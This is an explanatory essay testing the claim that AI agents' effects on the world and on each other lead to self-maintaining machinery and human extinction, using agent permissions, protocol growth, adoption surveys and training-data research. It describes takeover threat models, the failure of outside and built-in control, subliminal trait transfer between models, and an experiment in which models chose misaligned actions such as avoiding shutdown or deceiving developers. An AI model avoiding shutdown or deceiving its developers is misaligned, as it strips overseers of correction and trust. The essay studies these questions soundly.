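# How AI Systems' Actions on the World Shape Their Dealings with Each Other, and Whether One System or Many Would Decide the Future

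## The claim and the terms it uses

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as booking a flight, changing a piece of code or buying supplies, with little step-by-step direction. When many people and firms use them, agents work in surroundings that other agents have changed, and they deal with each other as well as with people. People disagree about where this leads. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who organises research projects on AI safety, argue that it leads to machinery that no longer depends on people and makes the Earth unliveable for them. An older debate asks whether one dominant AI system or many would decide the future. The two debates are connected because the number of powerful systems may affect whether anything can control them.

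An ordinary purchase illustrates most of the argument. Suppose a bakery company gives an AI agent access to its ordering system and tells it to keep two weeks of flour in stock. The agent emails the mills, and salespeople write back. But it asks every mill for a quote every day, at all hours, and the salespeople can't keep up, so the mills install agents to answer. Other bakeries notice that the first one now pays less for flour, and they buy agents too. Within a year, most messages about flour pass between machines, and the purchasing manager who set up the first agent reads a one-page summary each week.

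Human–AI interaction is what passes between the manager and her agent, here the instruction, her corrections and the Friday summary. AI–world interaction means an AI system changes something outside itself and the change persists. When the agent places an order, a lorry leaves the mill and the mill's stock record drops by two hundred sacks, and both changes remain after the agent shuts down. AI–AI interaction means one AI system's behaviour alters another's. This often happens by message, as when a mill's agent quotes a higher price and the bakery's agent orders less. It can also happen without any contact between the agents. If one bakery's agent buys heavily and the mill's list price rises, a rival bakery's agent reads the new price and changes its own order.

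In that last case a single purchase is both an AI–world and an AI–AI interaction, because the order changed the price and the price changed the other agent's behaviour. So the categories overlap, and anyone who counts only messages between agents will miss part of how they affect each other.

A feedback loop is a chain of effects in which a system's output returns as its input, amplified or damped. The flour market has loops of both kinds. Heavy buying raises the price, and the agents then buy less, which damps the original surge. But if the bakeries have told their agents to avoid shortages whatever the price, the agents order extra as a precaution when they see the mill's stock fall, which lowers the stock further and amplifies the surge by prompting still more orders.

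In the simplest model of a loop, each round multiplies the orders above the normal level by a fixed factor *g*. If *x*ₙ is the size of those extra orders in round *n*, then *x*ₙ = *g*ⁿ*x*₀. After ten rounds, 100 extra sacks become about 11 if *g* is 0.8 and about 619 if *g* is 1.2. A loop that pushes back against every change can still be unstable, because the correction can overshoot. If *g* is −1.2, orders swing above and below the normal level by growing amounts. In a real market *g* would not stay fixed for long, since mills run out of flour and bakeries run out of money.

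The model leaves out whether the loop runs through a person. In the first month the manager approved every large order, and she could have broken any loop by refusing an order. A year later some loops run from agent to price to agent without her, and Landry and Ellen worry about these loops.

### The claim as Landry wrote it

*How 'Human-Human' dynamics give way to 'Human-AI' and then 'AI-AI' dynamics* (Remmelt, 2022) consists of excerpts from notes on Landry's website. Remmelt Ellen, who writes on forums under his first name, compiled the excerpts and posted them on 27 December 2022. The argument is Landry's. Replying to a reader of a related post, *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen credited Landry with all the technical arguments and described his own part as translating them into something easier to grasp.

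The Mormon Transhumanist Association's admiring profile, *Forrest Landry*, describes Landry as a woodworker and software systems designer who founded Magic Flight, a maker of portable vaporizers, and wrote a book called *An Immanent Metaphysics*. Ellen helped launch AI Safety Camp, which hosts research projects, and coordinates those that aim to stop or pause AI development. Neither man comes from a university department or an AI company.

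Landry's sequence starts with people dealing with each other, before any AI system acts. Firms compete, investors want a return, and the bakery's owner asks the purchasing manager why flour costs so much. The first step of the claim is that these dealings lead to dealings between people and AI. They also push narrow AI, which works within one field, towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can take on tasks in many. In a March 2023 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry called this push likely because it rests on market forces and on some people's belief that general AI would be a cure-all. He compared it with the early marketing of the internet.

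In the second step, human–AI interaction leads to AI–world interaction. Landry calls this "bootstrapping", meaning that one kind of interaction supplies what the next kind needs to start. The bakery's agent is of little use without a login, a payment account and a list of approved mills. The manager grants these for ordinary reasons, and they remain in place for whatever more capable program replaces the agent.

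In Remmelt's account, the third step is that AI–world interactions "set the context and future for all manner of 'AI to AI' interactions". For example, a mill that installs its first agent in the second year sends it into a market where earlier agents' orders have already shaped prices, delivery schedules and message formats.

Landry ties the steps to stages of development. In his account, early systems interact with humans, systems near the threshold of general intelligence interact with the world, and systems past the threshold interact with themselves. He says the process moves the environment towards the conditions that machines need and away from those that people need to live. For machines, he lists the continuance of the substrate (the physical material that AI runs on, such as chips and the plants that make and power them), growth in its total volume, and growth in the rate of that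 growth. The excerpts give no figures for either kind of growth.

The excerpts are compressed notes, with nested bullet points and sentences broken across lines, so anyone who restates the claim in full sentences has to choose how much to read into phrases like "set the context". A reader on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, found the text almost impossible to read and compared it to "word salad". The reader added that it had no introduction or summary and looked like somebody's private notes. Ellen agreed that the text was internal notes and wrote that some passages would need five times the space in ordinary prose. Another reader liked the post and thought its ideas had already been widely discussed.

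### A modest reading and a strong one

On a modest reading, the claim is that early patterns influence later ones. Suppose the first bakery's agent splits every large order into ten small ones to get a better price, and the mills set up their agents to handle ten small orders. Agents that arrive later will probably split their orders too, even if splitting no longer gets a better price. On this reading, the inherited habit may be good or bad for people, and they may or may not be able to change it.

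On the strong reading, the sequence ends in human extinction whatever anyone does once AGI exists. Landry himself concludes this. *How 'Human-Human' dynamics give way to 'Human-AI' and then 'AI-AI' dynamics* states that if AGI comes to exist and continues to exist, changes in the environment will eventually be lethal to the whole human species. Other statements of the view go further. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory, states that the Earth becomes uninhabitable for biological life in general. All of these statements include human extinction, and "the strong reading" refers to that outcome from here on.

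The two readings can be stated as probabilities. Let *h* be a history of how people first used AI, and let *L* be some pattern in how AI systems deal with each other decades later. On the modest reading, there are at least two histories, *h*₁ and *h*₂, for which P(*L* | *h*₁) differs from P(*L* | *h*₂). On the strong reading, for every history *h* in which AGI comes to exist and persists, P(humans extinct by time *t* | *h*) approaches 1 as *t* grows. Both could be true, since early choices could change how and when extinction happens without changing whether it eventually does. But evidence that early choices affect how AI systems later deal with each other is not by itself evidence that extinction follows whatever those choices are.

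That limit is also too easy to satisfy by itself, because with any fixed yearly risk of extinction, such as from asteroids, the probability of extinction approaches 1 over time. So the strong reading also needs a cause and a timescale. The proposed cause is substrate-needs convergence, the thesis that self-maintaining machinery is under selection over time to create the physical conditions it needs, which differ from those people need. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this selection would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems.

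"Whatever anyone does" has an exception, which is to never build AGI. *Substrate Needs Convergence* presents this as the only way to be safe, and Ellen's work to stop or pause AI development fits with it. The strong reading applies only if AGI is built, which its advocates hope never happens.

Much then depends on the meaning of AGI, for which the two men offer different tests. In his interview with Rutt, Landry counted a system as general if it could respond in many fields. By that test he was willing to call GPT-4, which OpenAI released on the day of the interview, a kind of general intelligence. *The convergent dynamic we missed* adds a much harder condition, defining AGI as a population of connected parts that can maintain itself. Since every physical part wears out, the population must also produce replacements, which requires mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants,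 all run by the machinery. A system could pass the first test without coming close to passing the second. The strong reading requires the second, because a system that people have to repair still depends on people.

### What the strong reading needs

Four things have to be true together. If any one of them is false, the strong reading fails, and the modest one can survive.

1. Each step has to hold, and with more force than the modest reading asks of it. Competition between people has to carry AI all the way to self-maintaining machinery. People's use of AI has to give it enough access to run that machinery. And what AI systems do to the world has to come back to them as more machinery, so that the loop amplifies.

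2. Exogenous control has to fail. This means the limits placed on AI from outside it, such as market demand, law and the power to switch it off. Landry puts the failure of market incentives down to economic decoupling, a state in which AI-run production no longer needs human workers or human customers. On the off switch he remarks that once such systems exist, people's tendency to keep them running becomes overwhelming. Law gets no separate treatment in the excerpts and falls under a general statement that every external technique eventually fails. The wording is just as absolute in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of a dialogue by Landry: external alignment, which means keeping AI in line with human interests from outside, is "strictly impossible" in the long term.

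3. Endogenous control has to fail too. This means limits built into an AI system, such as trained values and self-correction. Landry gives three reasons for thinking that it must. Nobody, the system included, can fully simulate its effects in advance, detect all of them as they happen, or correct them afterwards. In the interview with The Jim Rutt Show he went beyond saying that such a system might turn out misaligned with human interests, and called misalignment guaranteed. He had called the push towards general AI only likely. The argument thus begins with a forecast about human incentives and ends with a claim of impossibility in principle, and the two need different kinds of support.

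4. The number of systems has to make no difference. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A multipolar outcome is a lasting state in which several powerful agents coexist and none can dictate to the rest. Ellen expects mass destruction "either way", whether one AI architecture comes to dominate the economy or several architectures work together over fast connections. An architecture is a design, however, and the other two terms are about who decides. Thousands of rival firms could run copies of one design, and a single world authority could run a dozen different ones. The strong reading has to hold in all of these cases.

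## How people's use of AI gives it ways to act on the world

A language model by itself only produces text. To order flour, it needs software that turns the text into a request and another system that accepts the request. People supply both, so Landry's "bootstrapping" step depends on what people grant, build, rely on and pay for, and on how much of that remains when a more capable system arrives.

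### Permission that outlasts the task

Suppose the bakery's purchasing manager at first wants an AI agent's help only with a flour shortage before Easter. She opens the stock system and clicks "allow" to give the agent access. Under OAuth, a standard that many online services use for this, the stock system then issues a token, a string of characters that works as a key. The agent's software sends the token with each request, so it never needs her password. A token has a scope, such as "read stock levels" or "place orders", and usually an expiry date. But the software often also receives a refresh token, which lets it get new tokens without asking her again. The access continues after the flour arrives, because ending it takes a separate step on a settings page that she has no reason to open. The access belongs to the agent's software, so any newer model that the supplier installs gets it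 too.

How much harm a leftover permission can do depends on its scope. Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after shared standards for agents, gave a hypothetical example to a Tokyo audience in September 2026, as the Japanese trade site @IT reports in *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所*. A shop owes a customer $48. The order record stores this as 4,800 cents, but the model drops the word "cents" when it calls the refund tool, and the tool pays out $4,800. The agent had all the permission it needed. A cap of $100 per refund would have stopped the payment, but someone has to think of setting one when granting access.

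In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report their survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as "scaling", and the percentages don't distinguish agents that can read a folder from agents that can spend money.

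Some firms probably couldn't list the permissions they have granted to AI systems, and an owner who doesn't know about a permission can't withdraw it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, among 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs small-business programme, 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. The alumni don't represent small firms in general.

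### Connections that later agents can use

A developer who wanted a model to work with a stock system used to write a connector for that pair. Connecting *n* models to *m* tools this way takes *n* × *m* connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common format for models' requests to tools. Each model and each tool needs to support it only once, which reduces the number of implementations to roughly *n* + *m*, as @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* explains. For 10 models and 200 tools, that means about 210 implementations instead of 2,000 connectors.

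MCP also makes the connection reusable. A mill that offers its price list over MCP to one bakery's agent can offer it to any other agent that uses the format, including future ones. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) does the same for agents that hand tasks to each other. The commentary *Ungovernable By Definition* counts more than 150 organisations behind A2A by April 2026. It also describes agent platforms that OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched that September, which all use MCP even though they run on different chips and models.

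The available counts are rough, but they show fast growth. According to Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026), Anthropic says that developers' kits for MCP are downloaded more than 700 million times a month, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Automated build systems can download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure doesn't measure the number of developers or agents using MCP. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, though that level may have been very low.

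A call may also just look something up. Miro (2026), which makes online whiteboards, counted more than 16 million MCP calls on its service from February to late September. In August, agents read a board in 57% of calls and wrote to one in 41%. Only the calls that wrote to a board were AI–world interactions with the board itself.

An agent needs more than a connection to pay for things. The mill needs to know which firm the agent acts for and whether that firm has agreed to pay, and the bakery wants a limit on the sum. Once the banks and mills have a way to handle these requirements for one agent, they can use it for the next. @IT reports that in July 2026 MCP's maintainers brought its authorisation rules closer to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving identity. None of the counts above shows how much money agents spend.

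### Why stopping gets harder

Suppose ten bakeries each spend $100,000 a year on flour, and an AI agent can cut that by 5%. The first bakery to use one saves $5,000 a year. Once all ten have agents, competition pushes down the price of bread, and most of the saving goes to customers. The bakeries are then little better off, but any bakery that gives up its agent pays $5,000 a year more for flour than its rivals and still has to sell at their price. All ten would lose little by giving up their agents together, but that is hard to arrange without a law.

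A firm can also lose the ability to do the work itself. For example, the clerk who dealt with every mill by telephone may retire without anyone replacing him, and the mills may eventually stop answering calls.

Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* summarises a 2026 survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, in which 78% of the small businesses using AI said that limiting access would slow their growth and 75% said it would hurt their bottom line. This is weak evidence that they depend on AI, because the Chamber lobbies for business and the owners were guessing about something that hadn't happened to them. It does suggest that many of them would oppose a restriction.

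Official adoption figures are much lower than those in such surveys. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Use has since risen to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's data by the consultant Kent Applied. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) calculated that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI over six surveys.

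Every two weeks, the Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The survey covers only businesses with employees, and it counts a firm that drafted one email with AI the same as one whose purchasing runs on agents. As Willison explains, the Bureau broadened the question in November 2025, so older figures aren't comparable. It changed the wording again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" after an executive order. The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%.

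Other surveys give different figures mainly because they ask different people. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Bureau's figure for firms, 18% at the end of 2025, with the 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

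How extensively firms use AI matters more for their dependence on it than how many firms use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by the economists Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, draws on a Census supplement covering November 2025 to January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Few firms can therefore have lost the people who could do the work without AI yet. Pressure from rivals could make firms dependent sooner, since it can do so without job cuts.

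### Delegating what people cannot check

A manager who checks everything her agent does can still correct it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people will check a shrinking share of what agents do, because machine work is getting cheaper faster than human checking. They number tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate, and give each task *i* two costs. In slightly simplified notation, these are:

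*A*(*i*) = *i* / *K*

*V*(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*

*A* is the cost of having a machine do the task. It falls as *K* rises, where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to the machine. *V* is the cost of having a human expert verify the result. It depends on the expert's wage *w* and experience *S*, and on *t*, the time until a mistake would come to light. Catalini and colleagues count this time as a cost because the expert remains answerable for undiscovered errors.

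Suppose an expert costs $50 an hour, *S* is 2, and the bakery will spend up to $100 on checking each task. A wrong invoice total takes six minutes to find, so checking it costs $2.50. Switching to a cheaper mill affects the bread over about 200 hours of baking, so checking it costs $5,000. If *K* doubles, the machine does both tasks at half the price, but the checking costs don't change.

Firms automate a task when *A* is below the wage, and can afford to check it when *V* is below their checking budget *B*. That gives four zones:

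| | Checking costs less than *B* | Checking costs *B* or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine cheaper than the wage** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Machine costs the wage or more** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As *K* grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Those in the right-hand column end up in the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm saves money by using the agent but can't afford to check its work. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use it anyway, since other people bear part of the loss when something goes wrong. One of their examples is software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. They also point out that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds.

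The main assumption is that checking needs human time. A firm could have a second AI system check the first, and then the cost of checking would fall with *K* as well. Catalini and colleagues reply that the two systems would share blind spots. In their equations, AI checking multiplies the rate at which agents drift from what people want, and they assume that the multiplier is much greater than 1. Much of their argument depends on that assumption. Checkers with different training, or ordinary software tests, might catch most errors in some fields and few in others. The need for human time also follows partly from their definitions. Once a check becomes measurable enough for a machine to run, they count it as execution rather than verification, so the verification that remains is human almost by definition.

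More computing power can't widen the gap forever, either. The share of tasks that machines do more cheaply is the smaller of 1 and *wK*, so it stops rising once *K* reaches 1/*w*. After that, the gap grows only if checking gets harder, for instance because *S* falls. Catalini and colleagues think *S* may well fall, because junior staff gain experience by doing the routine work that agents take over. They also list ways to prevent it, such as practice in simulations, tools that make agents' actions easier to inspect, and liability rules that give firms a reason to raise *B*.

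If they are right, people will let agents keep their access even after they stop monitoring how the agents use it. Landry's step depends on this, but also on the access continuing to grow.

### Revenue, chips and more AI

In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd describes a loop through which AI companies fund their growth. They spend their revenue on chips. With more chips, they can run more copies of a model and train better ones, and customers pay more for the result.

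Todd calls this the chip hardware loop. It works through chip production, where more money buys more chips of the current design, and chip technology, where spending on research and larger factories yields more computing power per dollar. Todd cites estimates that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year and that sales of data-centre chips by Nvidia, the largest maker, have more than doubled in each of three years. Multiplying the two growth rates shows that the computing power produced each year grows at least 2.6-fold. The sales figures exclude Google's own chips and the buildings and power supply that all the chips need.

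Whether the loop amplifies depends on what each round returns. By the estimates Todd uses, computing power at the leading AI companies grows by a factor of 3 to 4 each year, and revenue by a factor of 4 to 5. At the midpoints, 1% more computing power goes with about 1.2% more revenue, since ln 4.5 / ln 3.5 ≈ 1.2. If 1% more revenue then buys 1% more computing power, the loop amplifies, as the flour orders did when *g* was 1.2. The 1.2 probably overstates the effect of computing power alone, because algorithms also improved and customers learned of the products in the same years.

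Todd makes the stronger claim that each doubling of investment in chip technology has led to about five times the computing power. That figure comes from decades of history across the whole semiconductor industry, but a company that doubles its chip order this year gets at most twice as many chips.

Not all of the money comes from revenue yet. Todd reports that OpenAI had committed to spending around $1 trillion, mostly on computing infrastructure, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had raised about $94 billion by October 2025. OpenAI would need future revenue or more outside money to meet its commitments, and companies can cancel or renegotiate such commitments. Electricity is another limit. Todd estimates that AI data centres account for about 1% of electricity use. If their use doubled every year, it would exceed today's entire supply in seven years.

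Falling prices haven't reduced spending so far. Mazin Gilbert, director of the Agentic AI Foundation, said in Tokyo that the price of a token, the unit of text AI companies charge for, had fallen by more than 90% in a year while consumption rose about fiftyfold, @IT reports. If the price had fallen by exactly 90%, total spending would be about five times as large.

Chips can't build factories, so Todd adds a second hardware loop that runs through robots. Robots earn money, the money pays for more robots, and some of them build the solar panels and chip plants that the rest need. In today's economy, a firm that doubles its machinery soon runs short of workers. If it could build the workers too, doubling everything would roughly double output. Todd cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each raise economic growth to 30% a year. This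 loop comes much closer than the chip loop to the self-maintaining machinery in Ellen's definition of AGI. But it assumes a robot that can do nearly any job, which is the hardest part. Todd grants that robots may remain unable to do enough tasks, or that people may not allow them to.

### Evidence against bootstrapping

At least at first, businesses adopted AI more slowly than they had predicted. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' expectations with their use of AI six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 the forecasts were accurate. Just over 20% of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21% did. About three quarters of US employers still report no use, but the share using AI rose by seven percentage points in the eleven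 months to October 2026, so arguments that rely on slow adoption are weaker now than they were in 2023.

Profits are a more serious problem for the claim. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although far more large firms were scaling agents. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Customers who see no return should eventually spend less, and the chip loop would then lose the money that sustains it. That hasn't happened yet. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about 20% of respondents had limited their use of AI because of its running costs, while most planned to invest more. Eight in ten said AI had made them personally more productive, which may be enough to sustain subscriptions for some years.

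People also take permissions back. Zillow, an American property company, used an algorithm to price houses that it then bought and resold. The algorithm overvalued them, and in 2021 the company shut the business down. Catalini and colleagues cite the case as a warning about hidden risk, but it also shows people ending an algorithm's access to a very large budget. Zillow had a strong reason to act because it bore the losses itself. A firm whose agent harms strangers may hear about it late or never, and if its rivals all use agents too, it has more to lose by withdrawing its own.

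Earlier technologies didn't stay on the path set by their first uses. Todd points out that people who have electric lights don't keep buying more of them in a self-sustaining loop. MCP has also changed a great deal in two years. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, recalls that MCP's designers had in mind one AI application connecting to a program on the same computer, and describes how the July 2026 revision dropped the continuous connection that design relied on. The maintainers could change the protocol's basic design while it was carrying millions of calls, though they did so to let it carry more.

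American car factories, which Todd mentions for another reason, are harder to classify. Soon after the Second World War began, they switched to building military aircraft. Their first use hadn't fixed their later one, which counts against any strict form of bootstrapping. But the factories were valuable in wartime because they already existed, though their builders hadn't planned for bombers. Today's permissions, protocols and data centres could serve later AI systems in the same way. However, people decided what the factories would make in the 1940s, and in 2026 people still decide which agents get a token and which data centres get built.

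## How AI output shapes later AI systems

AI agents may post product pages, forum answers and code on the web. Companies that build language models collect text from the web to train new ones, so a page that one model wrote can change how a later model behaves. The two models interact even if they never run at the same time. AI systems also work on their successors directly, by writing code and running experiments for the companies that build them.

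### When each model learns from the last

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the set-up in which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed it. They trained one model on real data, the next on that model's output, and so on, and the models gradually lost information about the real data.

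A bell curve can collapse in the same way. Suppose the bakery's loaves weigh 800 grams on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 grams. The manager weighs 100 loaves and fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the average and spread that make those 100 weights most probable. She then draws 100 imaginary weights from the curve, discards the real ones, fits a new curve to the imaginary ones, and repeats.

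Each fitted curve comes out slightly too narrow on average, because the 100 weights lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With *n* samples, the expected variance (the standard deviation squared) is 1 − 1/*n* times that of the curve the samples came from. With 100 samples, each round takes away 1%, so after *m* rounds

E(σ²ₘ) = 0.99ᵐ × σ²₀

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of the original. Most runs end with less, because a few with a large variance pull the average up. In the median run only about 13% remains, which is a standard deviation of less than 4 grams. The centre of the curve also shifts by chance, typically by about 8 grams. At the start, roughly one loaf in 44 was at least 20 grams too light, but by the end the curve usually gives such a loaf almost no chance. A language model would similarly lose rare words and uncommon facts.

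Correcting the variance estimate doesn't prevent this narrowing. If the manager divides by 99 instead of 100, the expected variance stays constant, but the median variance across runs still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that biased estimates speed it up. Larger samples slow it down. With 10,000 loaves a round, the expected variance would fall by only 1% in 100 rounds, even without the correction.

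### Why keeping the original data helps

The manager could also keep the real weights and add each new batch to them. In round *n* she has 100*n* weights, and only the newest 100 add new sampling error. That error shifts the fit by 1/*n* as much as before, so its square is 1/*n*² as large. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 0.01/*n*² instead of 0.99. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total expected loss of variance stays below 2% however many rounds she runs.

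Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The error grows in proportion to the number of training rounds if new data replace the old, but stays below a fixed ceiling if new data are added to the old. If the training set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, the error grows slowly, like the logarithm of the number of rounds, but without limit, so a larger training set is not enough by itself to keep the error bounded.

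They then tested small language models on a collection of children's stories, training a new model from scratch in every round. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting held-out text. When the new stories were added to the earlier ones, the models did as well as before or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the test shows how to preserve a starting collection, whether or not people wrote it. Models that generate molecular structures also held steady over eight rounds when data accumulated.

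The results for pictures of faces were less reassuring. With replacement, the models eventually produced nearly the same face every time. With accumulation, they still varied major features such as gender, but they stopped generating details such as glasses, and the error kept rising slowly.

Researchers disagree about whether keeping real data in the training set prevents model collapse. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues found that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and other work argues that accumulating data only delays it. Part of the dispute is over the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as having avoided collapse if its error stays bounded, even if that error increases. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* reports that models trained on accumulated data did worse than models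 trained on real data alone.

In practice, developers seem to add to their training data more than they replace it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that the training sets for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion over three versions. Developers can also keep copies of the web from before AI text was common. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) likewise treats a mixture of original and AI-generated text as the realistic case. It uses "total collapse" only for a model that has lost all information about the original text and always produces the same token.

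But a mixture may contain too little new human text. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate data by removing noise step by step and are trained each round on a mix of fresh real data and synthetic data. When 10% of the mix was fresh, errors accumulated and the generated data drifted away from the real data. Developers can't easily control that share in data from the web because, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* notes, people can't distinguish much of the AI text there from human writing. Even a count of AI-written pages wouldn't show how much new human input the training data contains, since developers filter what they collect and people often correct AI text before they publish it.

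Outright collapse therefore seems unlikely for a developer who keeps old data, and a slow loss of rare material seems more plausible. Either would count somewhat against Landry's claim, because a feedback loop that degrades its own output weakens itself, and a developer who needs fresh human writing still depends on people.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that contain no reference to it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning. In their method, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, a "teacher" model is told, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The researchers then fine-tune (further train) a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

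Cloud and colleagues got this result reliably with several OpenAI models and also showed it with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. The trait passed only when teacher and student shared a base model, meaning the same network before fine-tuning. A plausible explanation is that, in networks that start from the same weights, the adjustments that make the teacher's numbers more likely also make mentions of cats more likely, and that other networks lack this link.

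The need for a shared base model greatly limits how traits can spread this way. The bakery's agent wouldn't pick up a habit from a mill's agent built on another company's model. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of a model to produce training data for another version with the same base. Removing every mention of the trait from the data wouldn't help in that case, because the data don't mention it.

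Subliminal learning may occur under even narrower conditions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The study covers models with public weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the explanation applies to the OpenAI models in the original experiment.

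### What models learn from text about AI

Web text also contains much discussion of AI, from research on deceptive systems to films about murderous computers. A model that learns from this text how AI assistants behave may behave that way itself. This would be a form of performative prediction, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of training data. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for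 one model and well in those added for the other.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. The synthetic documents covered the set of questions drawn from articles but not the set drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
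|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only their effect carried over to the textbook questions. But ordinary web text already contained many bad examples, so adding more may have changed little. Removing the discussion helped less than adding good examples, perhaps because a model that has never read about such situations has nothing to imitate.

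After this stage, known as pretraining, companies train a model further to be helpful and safe before releasing it. Tice and colleagues did the same with all four models. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one with good examples. The model with bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which a simple self-fulfilling prophecy wouldn't explain. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples late in pretraining, some of the harm remained after the safety training.

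These were small models answering questions with two options, and the cost of training ruled out repeat runs to measure how much chance affected the results. Choosing the better of two printed options is also very different from giving up real access to a bank account. Still, the four models differed only in their training text, so the experiment is good evidence that such text can shift behaviour. It supports the modest reading, that early patterns influence later ones, but not the strong one, because the training text moved behaviour towards what people want as easily as away from it. This was also a case of AI systems influencing other AI systems, since AI models wrote the roughly 15 million added documents, though people chose what they wrote about.

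One of the questions was whether a model designing its successor would build in the developers' goals or secretly build in its own. The question was hypothetical in this experiment, but AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones.

### How much AI research AI systems do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote all the code for the first Claude models themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic also says that AI able to build its own successors could make it harder for people to stay in control.

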